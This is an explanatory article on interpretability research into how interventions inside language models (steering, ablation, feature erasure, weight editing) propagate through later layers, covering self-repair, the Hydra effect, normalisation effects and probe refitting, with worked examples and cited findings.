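# Checking whether an intervention inside a language model has its predicted downstream effects

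## What does it mean to check an intervention's downstream effects?

An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to the numbers inside it. Researchers intervene to learn what a part of the model does or to alter how the model behaves. An intervention often changes a single layer out of several dozen. Every later layer then computes from altered numbers, and the effect on the output may be smaller or larger than the researcher expected, or of a different kind. Checking the downstream effects means stating beforehand what the change should do in later layers and in behaviour, and then measuring whether it does.

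Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the stream that enters layer i, and cᵢ is the layer's contribution. Two components produce cᵢ. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream vector and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays in the sum until another layer cancels it.

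Researchers intervene in four main ways. In steering, they add a direction, called the steering vector, to the activations (the model's internal numbers on a given input) while the model runs. A multiplier α sets the vector's strength. Adding a direction for concision, for example, should make the answers shorter. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input. Given the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they might zero one attention layer and see whether the logit of "baseball" falls. In erasure, they remove the directions from which a classifier could read some feature of the text. If they remove gender after "The king from Paris said that", "he" should no longer be more likely than "she" as the next word. In editing, they change the model's weights, so the change lasts. If they edit Wagner's sport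 to basketball, the model should give that answer in every conversation.

### Where to measure

Researchers can measure activations at the intervention site (the layer, token positions and tensor they change) to confirm that the change happened and to see how the altered activations compare with ordinary ones. The two often differ greatly. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared natural and altered activations for three common methods and found that all three pushed activations outside their natural distribution, even when the model then gave the intended answers.

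The basic quantity to measure in later layers is the downstream shift, the difference between the activations with and without the intervention. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measures this shift with three numbers per layer: the cosine similarity between the altered and unaltered residual streams, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of the shift onto the added direction. A researcher can also read a later layer with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a feature. A probe trained on ordinary activations may misread altered ones, so some checks use a refitted probe, which is trained again after the intervention.

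Behaviour means the model's output, which can be measured by anything from a single logit to a judge's score for a whole answer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used both internal and behavioural measures in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, at layer 16 of 34, read the activations at layer 20, and had a second language model score the generated text from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

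If the model's answer stays the same after an intervention, later layers may have cancelled the change, or they may never have used the added direction. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases. Both fall within what Grant and colleagues call the "behavioural null-space", the set of additions v for which the later computation ψ gives ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) on every input considered. The downstream shift can separate them, because it shrinks along the added direction if later layers cancel the change and can persist to the last layer if they don't use it.

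### Three ways to state a prediction

The simplest prediction, the frozen prediction, assumes that later components produce the same outputs as they did before the intervention. An added vector αd then reaches the last layer unchanged, and the unembedding matrix converts it into a change in the logits. This change is the direct effect. The total effect is the change in the logits when later components can respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, defined both effects for language models and showed why the direct effect is easy to compute: with the final rescaling factor held fixed, the logits are a sum of the layers' contributions. When they ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts like the one about Wagner, the total effect was much smaller than the direct effect, and at middle layers later components restored roughly 70 per cent of the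 lost logit. This kind of response is called compensation, or self-repair when it follows an ablation. The frozen prediction also misses any effect that a change at an earlier token has on the next word. Only attention carries information between token positions, so with attention frozen, the predicted effect is exactly zero.

A first-order estimate lets later components respond, but only in proportion to the change. Let φⱼ(h) be the activation of a later feature j, as a function of the residual stream h at the intervention site. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the estimate for an added direction d as

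φⱼ(h + αd) − φⱼ(h) ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) gives the rate at which the feature changes with each coordinate of the stream, and the dot product gives the feature's sensitivity along d. Similarly, for the logits, Δℓ ≈ αJd, where the Jacobian J collects the gradients of all the logits. Duan offers these formulas as motivation and does not test them as forecasts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) instead uses such formulas to divide the effect of steering among the features of one later layer, multiplying how fast each feature changes with the steering strength by how fast the output changes with that feature. Since layers pass information forward only through the residual stream, these products add up to the whole first-order effect, except for the part due to activations that the chosen features fail to describe.

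The first-order estimate holds only near the point where the researcher computes the gradient. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) raises this limit about a tool that averages Jacobians over many prompts and positions. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to LLaMA-2-7B at early, middle and late layers. Noise of 0.01 per cent of the activation's size grew with depth, relative to the residual stream, at whichever layer they added it. At 1 per cent, noise from an early layer still grew, but noise from middle and late layers shrank. An estimate based on very small changes would have wrongly predicted that the larger noise from middle and late layers would grow.

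The remaining option is to change the input so that the feature changes on its own, record the activations and outputs, and predict that the intervention will reproduce them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) did this with pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair held ten correct examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and the other held the same words wrongly matched. The steering vectors that worked best were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the paired activations in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At those lengths, they produced 54 per cent (Qwen) and 82 per cent (Llama) of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. Scaled down to the natural length, they produced 0.7 and 1.7 per cent. Steering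 therefore changed the answers without recreating the natural state at that site. The test covered one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked there, and the natural state may well be elsewhere or spread over several layers.

Shih and colleagues also report an intervention that passes this check. They fine-tuned a model to write down the state of a simple system after each move, then changed the internal value behind one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the changed state on 80 per cent of items in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other, compared with about 2 per cent for a change of the same rank in a random subspace.

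### A worked example

Suppose a unit vector d represents politeness. On one prompt, the residual stream's value along d is 2, and a researcher steers with α = 4, which raises it to 6. A later layer computes from the prompt's wording that the usual value is 2 and cancels half of any deviation from it. The deviation is 4, so the layer adds −2 along d. The value after the last layer is then 4, a measured shift of 2 from the unsteered value. If each unit along d raises the logit of "please" by 0.5, that logit rises by 1.

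The frozen prediction was a shift of 4 and a logit gain of 2, so steering produced only half of the predicted effect. The first-order estimate is exactly right: the later layer responds to each added unit with −0.5, so the net slope is 0.5 and the estimate is a shift of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Suppose the researcher now rewords the prompt so that the value at the site is 6 without any steering. The later layer computes a usual value of 6 from the new wording, so there is no deviation and it writes nothing. The natural shift is therefore 4, which is also larger than the shift from steering.

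Real components can write back only a limited amount. If the layer can write back at most 3 units, it can't halve the deviation at α = 10, which would take 5 units, and the first-order estimate also fails.

| Shift along d after the last layer | α = 4 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen prediction | 4 | 10 |
| First-order estimate | 2 | 5 |
| Natural change of the same size at the site | 4 | 10 |
| Measured | 2 | 7 |

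A mismatch is therefore always relative to a particular prediction. At α = 4, one researcher could correctly report that the intervention had less effect than predicted, and another that it had exactly the predicted effect, because they started from different predictions.

Some real layers behave like the invented one. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) scaled one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and found that the next layer's output opposed the change nearly linearly. In their linear description, a disturbance Δ along certain directions leaves the next layer as Δ + λΔ. A λ of −1 cancels the disturbance, and a positive λ reinforces it. The invented layer has λ = −0.5. For pairs of layers that showed this correction, they took the fifty directions with the largest shares of the earlier layer's contribution (together at least 15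 per cent of its variance) and found that values of λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. The frozen prediction is wrong in both clusters, while a first-order estimate accounts for both. The correction appeared in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

Ong and colleagues provide some evidence on how much modelling the later layers helps to predict steering's side effects. They first assumed that the steering vector reaches the later layer unchanged, and compared it there with the probe for each behaviour. Across three models, the predicted ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.25 to 0.34 for steering directions held out from the fitting. Passing the vector through a linear map between the two layers raised this to 0.35 to 0.39. Running the intervention and using the actual shift at the later layer gave 0.33 to 0.45, which is little better overall,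 so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. The linear map is a looser approximation than a Jacobian, because they fitted it to ordinary text. It captures how activations at the two layers vary together, which may differ from what the layers do to an added vector.

### The possible outcomes

A match means that the measured effect agrees with the stated prediction, within the noise. The next four terms describe the measured shift relative to the frozen prediction, which was a shift of 4 in the example. A shift between 0 and 4 is partial compensation, and a shift of 0 is full compensation. If the layer had subtracted one and a half times the deviation, the shift would have been −2, which is overcorrection because the sign is reversed. If the layer had added half the deviation, the shift would have been 6, which is amplification.

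*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports large amplification in one experiment. Changes to a vector's direction grew 24.8-fold by the last layer, while changes to its length that started out equally large grew 7.8-fold. But such figures depend on how the shift is measured. Jing and colleagues divide the shift by the length of the stream, because streams get longer with depth. On their measure, a shift that arrives unchanged in a stream twice as long counts as half absorbed, even though the frozen prediction was correct. This doesn't explain the reversal they found between small and large noise, since the unaltered stream is the same in both cases. The projection in *Detecting the Disturbance* isn't divided by stream length, and it also decayed over later layers, which is better evidence of real compensation.

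Downstream breakage is a different kind of failure, in which too strong an intervention makes the model produce repetitive or meaningless text. A behaviour score can still change on such text, but the change is little evidence about the behaviour. To guard against this, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact for each steering vector, and measured only within that range.

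The hardest outcome to notice is the expected effect produced by an unexpected route. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations "pernicious" when it switches on pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The model gives the predicted answer, and the researcher draws the wrong conclusion about how it normally reaches that answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models to test whether this could be detected. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On prompts like the one about the king, the distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour did worse than guessing at identifying these cases. It scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, so the successes by the wrong route tended to look more natural at the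 site.

A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove single neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred that search from using the directions that normally carry the answer. Because the test largely misses cases where only the combination is unnatural, the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are not an upper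 bound on how often interventions succeed by the wrong route.

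## When a component is ablated, how much do later layers restore?

Researchers first noticed self-repair while studying a single sentence pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream separately. Three "name mover" heads did most of the last step, which was to attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

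Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads with the largest influence after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained part of the effect. Two late heads in GPT-2 small attend to any earlier word that the model is about to repeat and lower that word's logit. In an ordinary run, they lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary". Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two heads suppress it less. They accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise in later heads' contributions to the logit difference after the ablation.

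The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, so their attention to "Mary" rises after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backup heads' input the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most of the backup heads hardly changed, so they must depend on something else in that output, which the experiment didn't identify.

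### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied compensation on a different task and in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. They used resample ablation on one layer at a time, at the last token, and took replacement values from 15 other prompts because the result varied a lot between replacements.

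The total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which surprised the researchers because an ablation also deprives later layers of an input they may need. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLP layers lower the logit of the leading word in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

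McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and fitted a line relating this sum to the direct effect of the ablated layer across the whole dataset. A slope of 1 would mean full compensation. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth, so these ablations still lowered the logit. The fit was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92 per cent of the variance. This measures how predictable the response was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the lost logit was restored, which was 70 per cent at middle layers. At layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the leading word's logit less than before, while attention played a larger part at earlier layers.

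### Measuring self-repair one head at a time

An attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their measure starts from the frozen prediction, under which the logit of the correct next token changes by exactly as much as the head's direct effect does. Any gap between the two changes must come from later computation:

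self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with the output it produces on unrelated text brings that contribution to about zero, so Δ(direct effect) is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value after removing a helpful head means later components contributed less to the logit without it, which Rushing and Nanda don't count as self-repair.

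Each attention head in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, was tested on 1 million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect, so the rest of the model made up for part of the loss. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, other Pythia models and Llama-7B. The repair was incomplete, so ablating an important head usually still lowered the logit.

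Self-repair was also very noisy. In Pythia-410M, the repair of a single head ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the whole direct effect on others, where the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects with no visible relation to the change in the logit. The clear linear relationship that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 therefore doesn't hold for single heads on general text, and a head's average self-repair is a poor predictor of what will happen on any one prompt.

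### What does the restoring?

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That was odd, because attention and MLP run side by side in each Pythia layer, so only the final normalisation comes between the last attention heads and the unembedding matrix. This normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length.

Let r be the final stream and w the unembedding vector of the correct token, so that the logit is r·w/S. An ablation changes the stream by Δh and the factor to S′, and the new logit is (r + Δh)·w/S′. If the direct effect is measured with the original factor, r·w equals S times the old logit and Δh·w equals S times Δ(direct effect). Substituting these and subtracting the old logit gives

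Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δ(direct effect)

If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term amplifies the existing logit. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 and a change in direct effect of −0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by about 0.21. The self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the direct effect, although no head or neuron has responded. With a logit of 5, the same ablation lowers the logit by 0.41 and the self-repair is only 0.09. Normalisation alone can therefore make the self-repair for one head differ widely between tokens.

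This kind of repair restores no information. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first and only makes the model more confident in the ranking left by the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablations shorten the stream because a head that strongly predicts the right token usually writes in the same direction as other components. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The figure is rough because they looked only at the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and capped the share on each token between 0 and 100 per cent to limit the influence of extreme values on the average. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

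The MLPs supply another part of the restoration. Suppose that a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron's −0.7x disappears too, and the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the neuron stops erasing part of the head's contribution. The same arithmetic applies to the suppression heads in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that restored the most on a given token typically had a negative contribution before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards.

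A few neurons account for much of the restoration. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined, a single neuron restored at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. But which neurons restore the effect varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons shift slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely cancel.

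### Does the ablation itself cause the repair?

An ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would, and some of the apparent repair may be a side effect. Rushing and Nanda raised this objection to their own results and compared three kinds of ablation on one last-layer head of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation made S/S′ greater than 1 in every case, mean ablation in 98.75 per cent of cases, and resample ablation in 90.66 per cent. Zero ablation of another last-layer head often raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been raising it too. Only normalisation follows that head, so this repair came entirely from rescaling.

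The objection is partly right, because zero ablation can exaggerate self-repair. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. But resample ablation still shortened the stream on nine out of ten tokens, so a better choice of ablation doesn't remove the effect. These percentages measure how often the ratio exceeded 1, not by how much, and Rushing and Nanda chose heads that showed the effect clearly.

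Wang and colleagues had avoided zero ablation for a different reason. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and setting the output to zero removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about who gave the drink to whom but kept the grammar.

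Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take the objection further. In their view all three kinds of ablation change the signal by an amount that the researcher hasn't chosen. They work with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise identical, and ask the model whether each is true. For a neuron with value a on the true statement and a′ on the false one, they place any replacement value v on a scale

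λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. The neuron's ordinary value on the true statement is λ = 1, the midpoint is 0, and the value from the false statement is −1.

Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is λ = −2. The researcher meant to remove the signal but has pushed the neuron well past its value on the false statement. If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8, zero would be λ = −10. Mean ablation is better on average, but it can also set the neuron far from the midpoint when a pair's two values are close together.

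Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to a series of λ values and measured at each one how much a later unit supported the verdict. If a later unit switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it responds in proportion, the contribution should follow a straight line:

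E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half-way points with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is a fixed link in the intact model, and that an ablation merely exposes it. The weights partly support this. Later units tended to have steeper slopes when the direction they read more closely matched the direction the early neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicted a unit's ordinary contribution about as well, so it isn't specific evidence about compensation.

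The evidence for a proportional response is fairly good within the range between the two natural values. It comes from one task, and from units that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the test could be applied to in the indirect-object task followed a line, all with negative slopes. A negative slope doesn't mean that a unit was subtracting anything before the ablation. The suppression heads in GPT-2 small were, but the backup heads subtracted little. A line can have a negative slope and still pass close to zero at λ = 1, which would describe a backup head well.

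On this account, the logit restoration is real, but the percentage restored depends on the ablation as well as the model. The later units' response levels off beyond λ = −1, so an ablation at λ = −10 should make compensation look weaker, relative to the damage, than one at λ = 0.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the cases they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. But Rushing and Nanda tracked one token's logit, which can be large, while Ahmad and colleagues tracked the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". The same rescaling adds less to a small gap than to a large logit. Swapping in a value from the opposite statement also may not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting an output tends to.

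### Do larger models restore more?

On the indirect-object task, larger models restored less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the restored amount exactly into its sources. Write D for the direct effect that the damage removes and H for the fall in the logit difference. Then

H = D − R − B − N

where R is the amount released by suppression heads that now suppress less, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, zeroing the ten most important name-copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51 and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

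Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The heads' direct effects differ in size from model to model, so they adjusted the ablations until each removed a similar direct effect.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed (D) | Fall in logit difference (H) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
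| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcorrected slightly, so their preference for the right name was a little stronger after the ablation than before it. The larger models restored less than half of the lost preference.

Part of the reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, suppression heads reduce the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The other attention heads also responded less in the larger models. At 410M, they made up for about 80 per cent of the loss that remained after suppression eased, compared with about 9 per cent at 12B.

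The backup heads in the 12B model still matter. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive ones at their ordinary outputs, so that they couldn't react to the ablation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30 logits. The net gain from all the responding attention heads was only 0.07 logits, possibly because other heads move the opposite way and cancel most of the help, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this. When they held both the backup and the suppression heads fixed, the total fall reached 1.02 logits, more than the direct effect that the ablation removed.

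*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the same kind of hold to measure how much a single head u restores after the ablation of a set S:

repair(u | S) = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated, u frozen)

Here m is the model's score on the task. The method finds candidate backup heads by ranking heads by how much more important they become once the main heads are ablated. This ranking correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests. The tests included induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and which Rushing and Nanda had thought exempt from self-repair. But even a correct ranking doesn't show how much any head restored.

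Compensation also occurs when nothing is deleted, which is good evidence that self-repair isn't purely a product of ablation. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits, as developers do to make models cheaper to run, which left the heads working but less accurate. With a deliberately crude rounding of ten heads in Pythia-410M, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55 per cent at 410M to 91 per cent at 12B, though not steadily in between.

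The decline with size is less certain as a general rule because the evidence comes from one templated task and mainly one family of models, although the OPT family showed a similar trend under rounding. McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70 per cent at its middle layers, more than twice as much as the Pythia model of similar size. They ablated whole layers on factual prompts, so the task and the component probably matter at least as much as the size.

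### Why does self-repair exist?

Nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce components that compensate for ablations. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so rewards a model for working without them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect.

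Self-repair may also be a by-product of a useful mechanism. The suppression heads stop a model from repeating a word merely because it appeared earlier. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small is somewhat overconfident overall, and that removing the direct effect of one suppression head makes it underconfident. A head that lowers the model's confidence in strong predictions will lower it less when an ablation weakens the prediction, whether or not this compensates for the ablation.

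Gupta and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They applied the final normalisation and unembedding after each layer to see what the model would predict at that point. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final level and then fell back. In the two largest, it was highest at the output, so suppression had less to correct. Over the training of four of the models, the size of this overshoot and the strength of suppression broadly rose and fell together. That is consistent with suppression developing to correct the overshoot, but they didn't intervene during training to test this.

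Rushing and Nanda offer a more general idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and many layers each reduce its error. If an ablation removes one component's correction, a later component can correct the error that remains. In one experiment supporting this, Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input, and the head's contribution fell in proportion to the amount added. In GPT-2 small, backup name movers also began copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

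Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output, and circuits in which one head prepares information for another are hard to describe as repeated corrections of a draft. The hypothesis may hold for only some components. Where it does hold, it would explain the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found, because a component that corrects a draft should respond to the draft's contents with or without an ablation.

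Models can also recover from corrupted input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still gave the right next number, although they had not been trained to handle errors. Garg and Beck treat this as related to recovery from ablation, but a separate problem. Number sequences are also so repetitive that the remaining entries may be enough to determine the answer.

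Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one traced the recovery across layers. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, a copy at a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as a copy at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer, copies at uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and by the last layers nearly all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift on question-answering tasks. In the ten-layer model, ablating up to all eight heads of one layer left accuracy close to normal on average across layers, so the recovery didn't depend on any single group of heads.

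Garg and Beck also checked how well a first-order estimate predicted the corruption's effect on the logit. When the activation moved only a quarter of the way from its clean value to its corrupted one, the estimate was close both on inputs the model recovered from and on those it got wrong. For the full change, the estimate's error was about eight times as large on the inputs the model got wrong. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences reduced the error in the small model and raised the level of corruption at which it still answered half of the sequences correctly from 40 to 90 per cent.

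## Is an erased feature really gone, and is it rebuilt in later layers?

Researchers erase a feature to find out whether a model needs it. Suppose they erase gender after "The king from Paris said that" and the model still prefers "he" to "she". To conclude that the model doesn't use gender to choose the pronoun, they need evidence that the erasure kept gender out of every later computation. The usual evidence is that the probe that originally detected gender no longer does, but this is weak evidence.

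This evidence also fits three explanations other than complete erasure. The activation may have held several copies of the feature, and the erasure may have removed only one. The erasure may have cleared the feature from that position, and a later layer may then have recomputed it, for example by attending back to "king". Or the feature may survive in the same activation in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read, such as the product of two coordinates.

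In all three situations, some information about the feature survived the erasure. Later layers compute only from the activations at the erased layer, so they can't restore a feature if no information about it remains at any token position. Training new probes helps tell the situations apart.

| Situation | Old probe, erased layer | New linear probe, erased layer | New nonlinear probe, erased layer | New linear probe, later layers |
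|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies remained | fails | works | works | usually works |
| A later layer recomputes the feature | fails | fails | fails | works |
| The feature survives in nonlinear form | fails | fails | works | may work |
| No information remains | fails | fails | fails | fails |

### Refitting the probe

The simplest erasure removes the one direction that a linear probe uses. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

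h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether an erased feature is really gone by training a new probe on the edited activation h′. A two-coordinate example shows why the feature might remain. Suppose the model stores a feature y, which is 0 or 1, in both coordinates, so that h = (y, y), and the original probe reads only the first. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a refitted probe can read y from the second coordinate without error. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second. The activation still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

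Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. In the example, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which differ by δ = (1, 1). Removing a direction ŵ leaves a difference of δ − (δ·ŵ)ŵ, which is zero only if ŵ points along δ. Removing the direction of (1, 1) would therefore erase y in one step. But a probe's direction usually differs from δ, because a probe learns to give less weight to noisy coordinates.

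Jiang ran the check on five kinds of four-layer model, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. The models learned three tasks: parity (whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far), counting how many brackets are open, and combining a series of permutations. On the bracket task, the probe at the transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 before the removal and 1.000 when refitted afterward. On parity, the probe at Mamba's last layer scored 0.987 before and 0.988 when refitted. Across 15 combinations of model and task, each trained four times, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

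The models' own accuracy gave no sign of this. Removing the probe's direction cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy on the bracket task, while on the other two tasks no model lost more than 4.9 per cent. A researcher who skipped the refitted probe would have concluded that the feature mattered for brackets and hardly at all for parity. (An appendix gives much larger single-direction losses on parity, 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, without explaining the difference. The near-zero losses are therefore less certain than the refitted accuracies.)

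Shrinking a feature doesn't erase it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter that scales some directions down without setting any to zero. If the filter multiplies activations by an invertible matrix A, changing a probe's weights from w to A⁻ᵀw and adjusting its constant term restores its old scores. For instance, if a coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, the new probe's weight on that coordinate is ten times larger. In practice, very strong shrinking can still make a probe hard to fit.

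### Removing a whole subspace

Iterative nullspace projection repeats the single-direction removal. Researchers train a linear probe, remove its direction, and train another on what remains, until no linear probe does better than chance. They then remove all the collected directions at once while the model runs.

Deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they encode, so Jiang compared each result with the deletion of a random subspace of the same dimension. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

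relative loss = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

A model that falls from 98 to 64 per cent on a two-way task, where chance is 50 per cent, has a relative loss of 0.34/0.48 = 0.71. On parity and permutations, deleting the probe subspace produced relative losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Deleting random subspaces produced losses of at most 0.04. The features had looked unimportant when only one direction was removed, but now appeared to account for most of the models' above-chance accuracy.

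Jiang found the same pattern in two larger pretrained models after fine-tuning them on parity. The drop was 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces in both models.

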